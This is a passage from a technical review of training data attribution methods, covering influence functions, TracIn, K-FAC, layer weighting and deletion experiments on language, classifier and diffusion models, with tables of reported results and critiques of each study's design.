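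In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found that models could learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" without ever seeing one in training, apparently from more common, related phrases such as "a few days".

Oba and colleagues got a more negative result. They inserted sentences about invented words into a small corpus, up to 100 times each. For some phenomena, the models failed to learn even from sentences that had the same structure as the test sentence and differed only in words other than the invented one. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped. The two results are compatible because Oba and colleagues tested whether a model can infer the properties of an unfamiliar word, while Patil and colleagues mostly tested familiar words in an unfamiliar arrangement.

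A corpus can also contain indirect evidence for a fact. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited part of a model's pretraining data and retrained the model on that part from a saved checkpoint. The model still learned some facts after they removed the documents that mentioned both of the entities each fact relates.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that some models did better on certain constructions when direct evidence for them was filtered out of the training corpus. For questions, the paper suggests that the removed sentences were unusually complex, so the remaining text was easier to learn from. A change in accuracy after filtering may therefore come from a general change in the corpus rather than from the missing property.

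### Four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts

Sindlinger and colleagues used the three steps to test attribution. They trained models with the GPT-2 design on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, using 125 million parameters for the smaller corpora and 356 million for the largest. They chose four phenomena that plausibly depend on specific sentences:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
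- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Islands, where a question word has to stay with its noun: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

To test facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences, and counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. Because of the finding by Nadkarni and colleagues, they filtered out sentences that mention either entity alone as well as those that mention both. They kept sentences that mention only one of the two entities if that entity is very common, since deleting every sentence about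 France, for example, would change the whole corpus.

The table shows how filtering affected the largest models.

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Queries only the full model got right | Queries only the filtered model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
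| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the attribution test on the queries that only the full model got right, since these should depend on the removed sentences. But they trained each model once, with the data in a different order for the full and filtered versions, so some answers would have changed anyway. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, more than half of the 261 Wikipedia facts may not depend on the removed sentences, in which case no attribution method could trace them there. The estimated share is about 30% for reflexives and almost zero for quantifiers and polarity items.

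They then scored a sample of 5 million sentences with GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. All three used compressed gradients and cosine similarity, so the methods differed only in how they treated curvature. The table shows what share of the ten sentences with the highest contrastive scores had the property.

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
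| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best gradient method for all four phenomena. On a smaller sample, EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction made almost no difference (56.1% on average, against 55.9% without it). TrackStar was slightly better than K-FAC on facts, but no method got above 35% with the openly licensed text or 26% with Wikipedia.

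BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision. It matched the best gradient method on islands and did worse on everything else. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for "himself". The filter for reflexives also matched words, so BM25 was in effect applying the same test that defined the correct answers. Its perfect score on reflexives does not show that it found the sentences the model learned from.

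The gradient scores also depend on how the queries are selected. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a sentence as preferred if its total log-probability was higher, which favours shorter sentences. When they used the average log-probability per token instead, K-FAC's precision rose from 30.3% to 46.2% for reflexives and fell from 50.9% to 27.5% for polarity items, where only eight queries remained. K-FAC scored higher than the other two gradient methods with both measures.

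Errors in the filters add more uncertainty. In a hand check of 100 candidate sentences, only 62% of the sentences the island filter caught had the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences with the construction. The quantifier filter was better, with 93% precision and 78% recall. An island precision of 50% could therefore be too high or too low.

The results for reflexives also suggest that precision partly measures how closely the retrieved sentences resemble the query. Precision was considerably higher in models trained on less text. Yet the 68-million-token model did slightly better when trained without the reflexive sentences (61.7%) than with them (58.1%), so there is no sign that it learned the rule from them. In the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved contained the same reflexive as the query.

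### The top-ranked sentences without the property

Most of K-FAC's other top results for the grammatical queries were still relevant. A query like "The boy hurt himself" might retrieve "The boy hurt his knee", which has a pronoun that agrees with "boy" but no reflexive. For polarity items, some results contained a negation without a polarity item, or the reverse.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. The precision figures counted only sentences with both entities as hits. This penalized methods for retrieving single-entity sentences, many of which Sindlinger and colleagues had filtered out as possible causes of the model's answer. A sentence that mentions only Paris, for example, could make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about capitals.

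Some of these results probably come from the scoring method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." With cosine similarity, a single name counts for more in a very short text, so normalization seems to have raised the rank of examples with little content.

### Ranking with and without the incorrect sentence

Sindlinger and colleagues checked how much the contrast adds by ranking the same training sentences three ways: by the contrastive score, by influence on the correct sentence alone, and by negative influence on the incorrect sentence alone. They kept the model, queries and curvature approximation the same, so any difference in results comes from the ranking.

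For facts, islands and quantifiers after "there", the correct sentence alone did about as well as the contrast. For reflexives and polarity items, the contrast had much higher precision than either sentence alone. The incorrect sentence was generally the weaker signal. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that it contains only one of many possible errors (such as "herself" or "themselves"), whereas there is one correct form.

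The difference between phenomena may come from what else is in the query. "There are few cars" consists largely of the construction being tested. In "The boy hurt himself", much of the gradient may come from predicting words about boys and injuries, and contrasting it with a reference output removes most of that. So a reference output seems to matter most when the property is a small part of the text, as it usually is when a long answer contains one wrong name.

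Part of the gain in precision in the reflexive test may come from better word matching, as it did for BM25. Subtracting the two sentences focuses the score on "himself", and the filter counts any sentence with a matching reflexive as a hit. The polarity result is less affected because "anymore" appears in both sentences, but it rests on only 33 queries.

### Removing influential sentences that lack the property

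Dai and colleagues tested whether indirect evidence matters by removing it. They used the 15 phenomena and the filters from Patil and colleagues, and trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, varying only the initial parameters. For each phenomenon, they used a few hundred minimal pairs to compute influence on the logistic margin loss, which compares the two sentences in each pair. They kept the other pairs for testing.

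They ranked the whole corpus with EK-FAC, set aside every sentence that the filter marked as direct evidence, and removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they retrained each model with the same initial parameters and the same data order. They compared the result with removing three other groups of 60,000 sentences:

- Random sentences without direct evidence, matched to the influential ones in length and word frequency.
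- The sentences without direct evidence that BM25 ranked highest for the words in the minimal pairs.
- Random sentences with direct evidence, for the five phenomena that had enough of them.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones did, for every phenomenon in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives accuracy on the test pairs for nine of the phenomena, averaged over the five models.

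| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Random removed | BM25 removed | Direct removed | Influential indirect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement with listed nouns | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Passives | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
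| Quantifiers like "at least" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| Reflexives across a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | – | 33.6% |
| Reflexives at the front ("It's herself who…") | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | – | 6.3% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | – | 42.0% |
| "Ever" in questions | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | – | 3.7% |

The BM25 group usually had no more effect than random sentences, so sharing words with the test pairs does not explain the result. However, Dai and colleagues searched for all the words in hundreds of pairs at once, including words that appear in both sentences of a pair. Searching only for the words that distinguish the two sentences might have had more effect.

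In the control, removing direct evidence did less harm than removing indirect evidence in all five cases, but this does not show that indirect evidence matters more per sentence. The direct sentences removed were a random sample, while the indirect ones were the most influential in the corpus. The removal also left between 13% and 87% of the direct evidence in place.

Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's evidence. Across the 11 phenomena where this comparison was possible, the influential sentences met some of the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched random sentences.

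The largest falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. A model that had learned nothing about fronted reflexives would probably choose the right sentence about half the time, but accuracy fell to 6.3%, so the retrained models consistently chose the wrong one. The test pairs come from the same templates as the pairs used to compute influence, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for poorly learned phenomena, the removal may only have shifted the model's preferences about those templates. The smaller falls on well-learned phenomena are therefore better evidence about grammar. For example, accuracy on determiner agreement ("those horses", not "that horses") fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, while random removal left it unchanged.

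These results favour influence functions much more than those of *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, in which deleting high-ranking fine-tuning examples did not reliably change the model's behaviour as predicted. Both experiments deleted 2.5% of the training data. One possible reason for the difference is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models could learn the grammar only from that corpus. A fine-tuned model may already have been able to decline questions before fine-tuning.

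### Low precision and real causes

Dai and colleagues also measured what fraction of each ranking was direct evidence, which is the same as precision in the test by Sindlinger and colleagues.

| Phenomenon | Share of corpus | Share of top 100 | Share of top 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 1.17% | 90.0% | 14.9% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 2.82% | 66.2% | 15.1% |
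| Passives | 4.30% | 29.4% | 12.7% |
| Reflexives across a relative clause | 0.01% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The two studies agree on quantifiers after "there", where most of the top-ranked sentences are direct evidence. Reflexives across a relative clause are at the other extreme, with a precision of 1.4%. That would normally count as a failed attribution, but removing the influential sentences without the construction lowered accuracy by 28.6 points more than random removal did. One of those sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The filter did not count it as direct evidence because its reflexive agrees with a subject some words away but there is no relative clause between them.

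A top-ranked example can therefore lack the property and still be a real cause, so low precision is not by itself an attribution error. The verification step in the filtering design doesn't rule this out because, as Nadkarni and colleagues note, an intervention can establish a cause without establishing that it was the only one. If a model fails without the sentences that have the property, those sentences were necessary, but others may have been too.

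The line between direct and indirect evidence also depends on the filter. For determiner agreement, Dai and colleagues counted "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence because "products" was not on the filter's list of nouns. Most linguists would call it direct evidence. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many other direct examples the filters had missed, so some of the effect they attribute to indirect evidence may come from direct examples.

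The result from Dai and colleagues also doesn't show that the misses in Sindlinger and colleagues' study were causes. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at ten sentences per query and never retrained without the ones that lacked the property. Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences together, which shows that the group mattered but not that any particular sentence did. Some of the sentences that mention only Paris may be causes, and others may rank highly because they are short. Retraining without them could distinguish these cases, but Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 H100 GPU-hours to train their 275 small models, and it is unclear whether larger models rely on the same kinds of evidence.

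## Comparisons of which weights to use when weights are shared

Every gradient score is a sum over weights. A plain dot product multiplies the query's gradient on each weight by the training example's gradient on the same weight and adds up the products. Most training examples have gradients on most of the same weights, so a training example can get a large score even when it is largely unrelated to the query. Using every weight of a large model also takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use only the last layer. Grosse and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Feldman and Zhang that scores computed on a single layer miss part of an example's influence. Researchers who have to leave weights out therefore need to know which ones to keep.

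### Two examples that push on one bias

Suppose a classifier scores how toxic a comment is by adding up one weight for each word in the comment, plus a bias that is the same for every comment. Comment A contains "fool" and is labeled "toxic", so a training step on it raises the weight for "fool" and the bias by 1 each. Comment B contains "thanks" and is labeled "harmless", so a training step on it lowers the weight for "thanks" and the bias by 1 each. The query is another toxic comment that contains "fool".

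| Weight | Push from A | Push from B | Total change | A's score for the query | B's score for the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fool" | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| "thanks" | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All weights | | | | 2 | −1 |

The bias never changes, but it accounts for half of A's score and all of B's. A third comment that the model predicted badly might push the bias up by 3. That comment would then score 3 and rank above A, even though it doesn't contain "fool". A contrastive score would not help, because with only two possible labels it leaves the ranking unchanged.

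The scores through the bias can still be right about a single step. If someone deleted B and repeated the step, nothing would oppose A's push, so the bias would rise by 1. B's score of −1 correctly predicts the effect on the query. The prediction fails later, when other comments push the bias back.

Unlike TracIn, an influence function corrects for this using the curvature of the loss. With a squared-error loss and 1,000 comments that each contain a different word, the total loss has curvature 1,000 along the bias and 1 along each word's weight, so the bias would almost disappear from the influence scores.

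### The cancellation ratio

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, call this effect cancellation. To measure it for a group of weights *W*, they divide the total length of the training examples' gradients by the distance the weights actually moved:

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i \eta_c\,\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

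Here *c* runs over the checkpoints and *i* over the training examples. In the toy classifier, the ratio is 1 for the "fool" weight and infinite for the bias. Yeh and colleagues argue for leaving out weights with a high ratio, because they add a lot to the scores but change little during training.

However, a group of weights can have a high ratio without any cancellation. The weights for "fool" and "thanks" each get one push of length 1, for a total of 2. Together they move a distance of √2, so their ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41, although nothing opposes either push. With 1,000 such weights, the ratio would be about 32.

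Yeh and colleagues first tried the idea on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. Apart from its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases. The total gradient length was similar for the biases and the other weights, but the biases moved only 0.74 while the other weights moved 4.37, so the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights.

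They then tested the scores by deletion. For each test article, they removed either its strongest proponents or its strongest opponents, retrained the network and measured the change in its prediction for the right class. Removing proponents should lower that prediction, and removing opponents should raise it. With biases included, TracIn's average changes were −0.036 for proponents and 0.011 for opponents. Without the biases, they were −0.065 and 0.046. (The paper's text seems to swap the labels of the two tests. These figures follow its definitions and agree with its table of layers.) Dropping the biases, which were 102 of more than 21,000 parameters, made the scores considerably better.

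The next comparison was between layers, with biases left out. Gradient similarity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two test articles.

| Weights | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
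| Last layer | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Yeh and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because, by the last layers, the network has reduced each article to features that many articles share, which makes their gradients similar.

The two early layers clearly did better than the two late ones. But four layers of one network are little evidence that cancellation is the cause. The first layer also had 3.2 million parameters and the last only 440, and gradients on the embeddings of different words can't overlap, so low similarity there is partly automatic. The first layer did about as well as all the layers together, so its main advantage is that it is easier to compute.

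### TracIn on word embeddings

Applying TracIn to the embeddings takes little work because a text has no gradient on the embeddings of words it does not contain. Only words that appear in both texts contribute to the score. At one checkpoint, TracIn-WE is

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,q)=\sum_{w\,\in\,z\,\cap\,q}\nabla_w L(q)^{\top}\,\nabla_w L(z)$$

where ∇_w is the gradient on the embedding of word *w*. A variant keeps only the ten positions in each text with the largest gradients.

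The gradient on a word embedding passes back through every later layer and so depends on the context, which means the score reflects more than the number of shared words. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair of sentences, "I do not like him" follows from finding someone annoying. In a second pair, "I do not like to read" follows from finding reading boring. The word "not" contributed 0.34 to the score between these two pairs. It contributed −0.12 to the score between the first pair and one in which "I do not hate burying myself in books" contradicts finding reading boring, and −0.05 when the other text used "not" in the phrase "not only".

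The sum can also show which words link two texts. For example, one harmless training comment was an opponent of two toxic test comments. The word "lazy" contributed −7.6 to its total score of −9.2 for one of them, and "end" contributed −3.12 to its total of −3.45 for the other.

Many models add markers at the start and end of every input, so even texts with no ordinary words in common share these markers. The gradients on the markers depend on the whole text. In a comparison based on these gradients, "I don't like him" scored 1.15 with "She doesn't love to read" and −0.05 with an unrelated sentence about playing music.

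### Deletion tests for single predictions

For the main tests, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text model, on three classification tasks. They removed between 10 and 100 examples at a time (up to 5,000 on the task with sentence pairs) and retrained ten times for each number removed. The table gives the average change after removing proponents, followed by the average change after removing opponents. The method in the TF-IDF row replaces the last layer's similarity with word overlap but keeps the part of the score that comes from the loss.

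| Score | Toxicity, BERT | News topics, BERT | Sentence pairs, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008, 0.014 | −0.018, 0.033 | – | −0.011, 0.023 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.021, 0.028 | 0.006, 0.026 | 0.001, 0.003 |
| TF-IDF | −0.067, 0.063 | −0.090, 0.072 | −0.004, 0.005 | −0.001, 0.006 |
| TracIn-WE, top ten positions | −0.099, 0.151 | −0.174, 0.131 | −0.198, 0.169 | −0.038, 0.030 |

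On BERT, the embedding scores did far better than the last-layer scores. Word overlap explains part of the gain on toxicity and news but almost none of it on sentence pairs, where a single "not" can reverse the label. The RoBERTa result is much weaker, since its standard deviations are about 0.02.

TracIn-WE scores were also useful for fixing mistakes. For each of 40 misclassified comments about which the model was uncertain, Yeh and colleagues removed 50 opponents of the correct label from the training data and retrained the model. This fixed the mistake 73% of the time with TracIn-WE and 33% of the time with the last-layer influence function. Retraining without removing anything fixed it 30% of the time, so removing the opponents found with the last-layer scores had almost no effect.

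The last layer may have done so badly mainly because examples with large gradients got strong scores for many queries, rather than because of cancellation. On the toxicity data, 49 of the last layer's top 100 examples were also in the top 100 by the loss term alone, which does not depend on the query. The strongest proponent of one test comment was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of the 40 comments. Normalization addresses this familiar problem, but Yeh and colleagues did not test a normalized last-layer score.

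Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation. To test the method without shared words, the experiment used only the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with the query. When the embeddings could change during training, no method found comments whose removal had the expected effect. With the embeddings frozen, TracIn-WE produced changes of −0.018 and 0.026, compared with −0.006 and 0.010 for the last layer. Leaving out the markers and other common tokens removed the effect. Yet the weights that gave the best scores were frozen, so their cancellation ratio is infinite by definition. Since training did not change these weights, their gradients worked as a measure of how similarly the model treats two texts.

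Yeh and colleagues limit their conclusion to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification score. They did not test last-layer TracIn on generative tasks, and they say the result may not hold there.

### Filtering a whole dataset

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the choice of layers on four larger or newer models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, with up to 4,500 training examples each. For each task they:

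1. Flipped 20% of the training labels.
2. Fine-tuned the model with LoRA matrices in the attention layers.
3. Scored every training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, using one group of weights at a time.
4. Removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured accuracy on a test set.

All experiments were repeated with ten random seeds. The table shows how often each group of weights beat the others with TracIn and averaged scores.

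| Weights | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention layers, first quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Early and middle attention layers did best on the three newer models. On RoBERTa-Large, the embeddings did best with TracIn, while later attention layers did best with cosine similarity and DataInf. The paper's title overstates its results, because the embeddings (the first layer) beat the classification head (the last) on all four models with both TracIn and cosine similarity.

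The cancellation ratio barely predicted accuracy. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 within groups of weights, and from −0.4 to 0.3 when Vitel and Chhabra calculated it for each scoring method. On Llama, the classification head had a lower average ratio than the first quarter of the attention layers (3.1 versus 8.4) but gave much worse results. However, Vitel and Chhabra estimated the ratio from a single checkpoint, while Yeh and colleagues added it up over training. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning, so the ratio for the embeddings describes changes that did not happen.

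The Llama results also cast doubt on the whole approach. Removing 30% of the examples at random won 64% of its comparisons, the same share as the best setting that averaged scores. Many examples with flipped labels were at the top of the influence ranking instead of the bottom. Vitel and Chhabra later found a setting with a better average rank than random removal, 6.8 against 9.4, by using one kind of LoRA matrix in a single layer and replacing the average with a vote. But they chose the matrix and layer by how many flipped labels the scores caught, which someone with ordinary data could not do without knowing which labels are wrong.

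### A counterexample with cancelling weights

Vitel and Chhabra also present a theorem to show that weights with high cancellation can be useful. They consider one noisy and one clean training example, a weight θ with little cancellation, and a weight ω on which the two examples' gradients almost cancel. The theorem states that for some validation example, the gap between the two training examples' scores is larger with both weights than with θ alone.

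Suppose the noisy example has gradient −2 on θ and −1 on ω, and the clean example has gradient 1 on both. The validation example has gradient 1 on θ.

| Validation gradient on ω | Noisy example's score | Clean example's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω left out | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −5 | 3 | −4 | 7 |

Including ω widens the gap in the second row and narrows it in the third, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that both can happen. They don't discuss the weakness shown in the last row, where the gap is largest but the clean example now looks harmful and the noisy one helpful, because the theorem doesn't account for the direction of the difference.

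The proof also assumes that at least one validation example has gradients on θ and ω that widen the gap. The paper calls this typical but does not prove it. The theorem therefore refutes the rule of always dropping cancelling weights, but it does not show how often keeping them helps.

### Voting instead of averaging

A score can also go wrong when it combines results across layers and validation examples, because one very large value can outweigh all the others. In the voting method, each combination of a layer and a validation example gives *k* votes to the training example with the lowest influence, *k* − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. Engineers then remove the training examples with the most votes. Here is a small case with one validation example, three layers and *k* = 2:

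| Training example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

A ranks as the most harmful example in two of the three layers, so voting would remove it first. But its score in layer 3 gives it the highest average, so averaging would remove B first.

In the main experiments, *k* was 30. Voting made a large difference on Mistral, as measured by win rates against all the other settings. Random removal had a win rate of 0.43.

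| Setting | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, word embeddings | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| TracIn, first quarter of attention layers | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| TracIn, classification head | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| DataInf, first quarter of attention layers | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity, first quarter of attention layers | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The result for the classification head matters most for the argument about cancellation. On a sentiment task, filtering with the head's TracIn scores gave 74.1% accuracy with averaging and 90.3% with voting. Vitel and Chhabra reached 93.8% by removing every flipped label. Averaging and voting used the same weights and gradients, so cancellation had not destroyed the information in the last layer. Voting also ignores validation examples that the model gets wrong, but a method that adds up ranks ignores them too, and it raised the head's win rate only to 0.32.

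Voting made cosine similarity worse. Cosine scores already lie between −1 and 1, so large values can't dominate in the same way, and counting only the bottom of each ranking discards information.

### What the two deletion tests measure

Yeh and colleagues chose training examples for one prediction, removed at most 100 of 50,000 in the toxicity and news tests, and checked whether that prediction changed. Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores for 500 validation examples, removed about 1,350 of 4,500 training examples, and measured accuracy on a whole test set. A training example can strongly affect the prediction for one comment while barely changing average accuracy.

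The results are therefore compatible. There is good evidence that the embeddings are better than the last layer for explaining a single classification, at least with BERT. Yeh and colleagues did not test BERT's middle layers, which may be better still. For cleaning a dataset, early and middle attention layers are a better first choice on the newer models, and how scores are combined can matter as much as which layer is used.

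Neither main experiment covers text generation, but Vitel and Chhabra ran a smaller test on grammar and mathematics tasks in which the model writes out its answer. Early layers did worst, and the best scores generally came from layers 20 to 24, well past the middle of both models. However, the test counted any training example from the query's category as correct, which favours similarity to the query.

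### Learning how much each layer should count

Instead of keeping some layers and dropping others, one can give each layer a weight. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn these weights without any labelled examples of correct attribution. For each query they maximize

$$\frac{\text{average of the }k\text{ highest scores}}{\sqrt{\text{sum of all squared scores}}}$$

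which rewards weights that make a few training examples stand out from the rest. Suppose one layer gives four training examples the scores 3, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1, −1, 1 and −1. With *k* = 1, the value is 3/3 = 1 for the first layer alone. Adding the other layer gives scores of 4, −1, 1 and −1, and the value falls to 4/√19 = 0.92. The method would therefore reduce the weight of the layer whose scores offset each other.

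It would also favour a layer that gives one irrelevant example a huge score, so it needs an independent check. Li, Le and colleagues used retraining. For GPT-2-small, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, the learned weights raised the LDS for all four methods they tested:

| Method | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |
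| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 |

This is direct evidence that the choice of weights matters in a generative language model. The choice still matters after correcting for curvature, since learned weights also improved EK-FAC. But EK-FAC with equal weights did better than TracIn with learned ones, so learned weights do not replace the correction. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, learned weights raised TracIn's LDS from 0.114 to 0.239, slightly ahead of TRAK with learned weights.

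### One matrix at every token position

A language model uses the same weight matrices at every token position, so gradients can also reinforce or cancel each other within one text. K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices, was originally derived for layers that process each example once. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, describe two ways to extend it:

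- K-FAC-expand treats every position as a separate example. It multiplies activations and output gradients at each position and ignores products between positions.
- K-FAC-reduce first averages the activations over the positions and adds up the output gradients, then multiplies the results.

In a simple example, a text has two tokens and a single label, and the model has one weight. The activations are 2 and 1, and the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is 1. The exact curvature is the square of the summed products.

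| Output gradients | Exact curvature | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (2 + 1)² = 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 and −1 | (2 − 1)² = 1 | 5 | 0 |

Expand gives the same result whether the positions agree or cancel, so in an influence function it would make the weight count too much when they agree and too little when they cancel. Reduce is exact in the first row but gives zero curvature in the second.

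Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that expand and reduce are each exact for a different kind of deep linear network (one without nonlinear steps) trained with squared error. Expand is exact if every position has its own loss, and reduce is exact if the network sums or averages the positions and has one loss per text. Language models have a loss at every position, which favours expand, but expand is not exact even for a very simple transformer because attention mixes information between positions. Fitting EK-FAC's eigenvalues to summed gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, partly corrects this error.

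Reduce took 70% as long as expand on a small version of GPT-2. Eschenhagen and colleagues found little difference in the results when they used the two forms to speed up training. In another experiment, which used the curvature to choose a regularization setting for an image classifier, expand gave better probability estimates but took about twice as long. None of these experiments measured attribution, so they don't show which form gives better influence scores.

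### Tied embeddings

Some language models also use one embedding matrix for two jobs: representing the input words and scoring the possible next words. The gradient on the matrix is then the sum of an input part and an output part, and the dot product between a query and a training example has four terms:

$$(g_{in}^{q}+g_{out}^{q})^{\top}(g_{in}^{z}+g_{out}^{z})=g_{in}^{q\top}g_{in}^{z}+g_{out}^{q\top}g_{out}^{z}+g_{in}^{q\top}g_{out}^{z}+g_{out}^{q\top}g_{in}^{z}$$

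The last term can link a query that produces the word "China" to a training text that only mentions China in its input. The output parts also cover the whole vocabulary, because each prediction raises the score of one word and lowers the others. Comparing only shared words, as TracIn-WE does, would therefore miss part of the score. A classifier doesn't have this problem because its output layer scores labels instead of words. This difference is one reason to doubt that the embedding results carry over to text generation.

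### Diffusion models

A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many steps, using the same network at every step, so a training image can push a weight up at one noise level and down at another. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) adapted TRAK to this process, but in the comparison by Li, Le and colleagues, the adapted version had a lower LDS than ordinary TRAK on all four image datasets. Changing the quantity whose gradient the method uses helped more. On a collection of artworks, DAS, which derives this quantity specifically for diffusion models, had an LDS of 0.305, compared with 0.184 for TRAK. Learned layer weights raised these figures to 0.316 and 0.222.

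The network also shares its weights across positions in the image. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) derives both the expand and reduce forms of K-FAC for this case.

The best weights also depend on which part of an image one wants to explain. Li, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on pictures with known subjects, styles and backgrounds, then generated images that combined them. They learned separate layer weights for subject, style and background. The table shows the percentage of the top ten training images that matched the generated image in each respect. The subjects, styles and backgrounds in this test were not used to learn the weights.

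| Layer weights learned for | Same subject | Same style | Same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| Subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

With equal weights, most of the top-ranked images matched in style. Weights learned for the subject more than doubled the share that matched in subject but halved the share that matched in style. The same gradients can therefore give quite different rankings depending on how each layer is weighted, though the test only counts matches and doesn't measure whether those images influenced the output.

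## Comparisons of methods with and without a reference output

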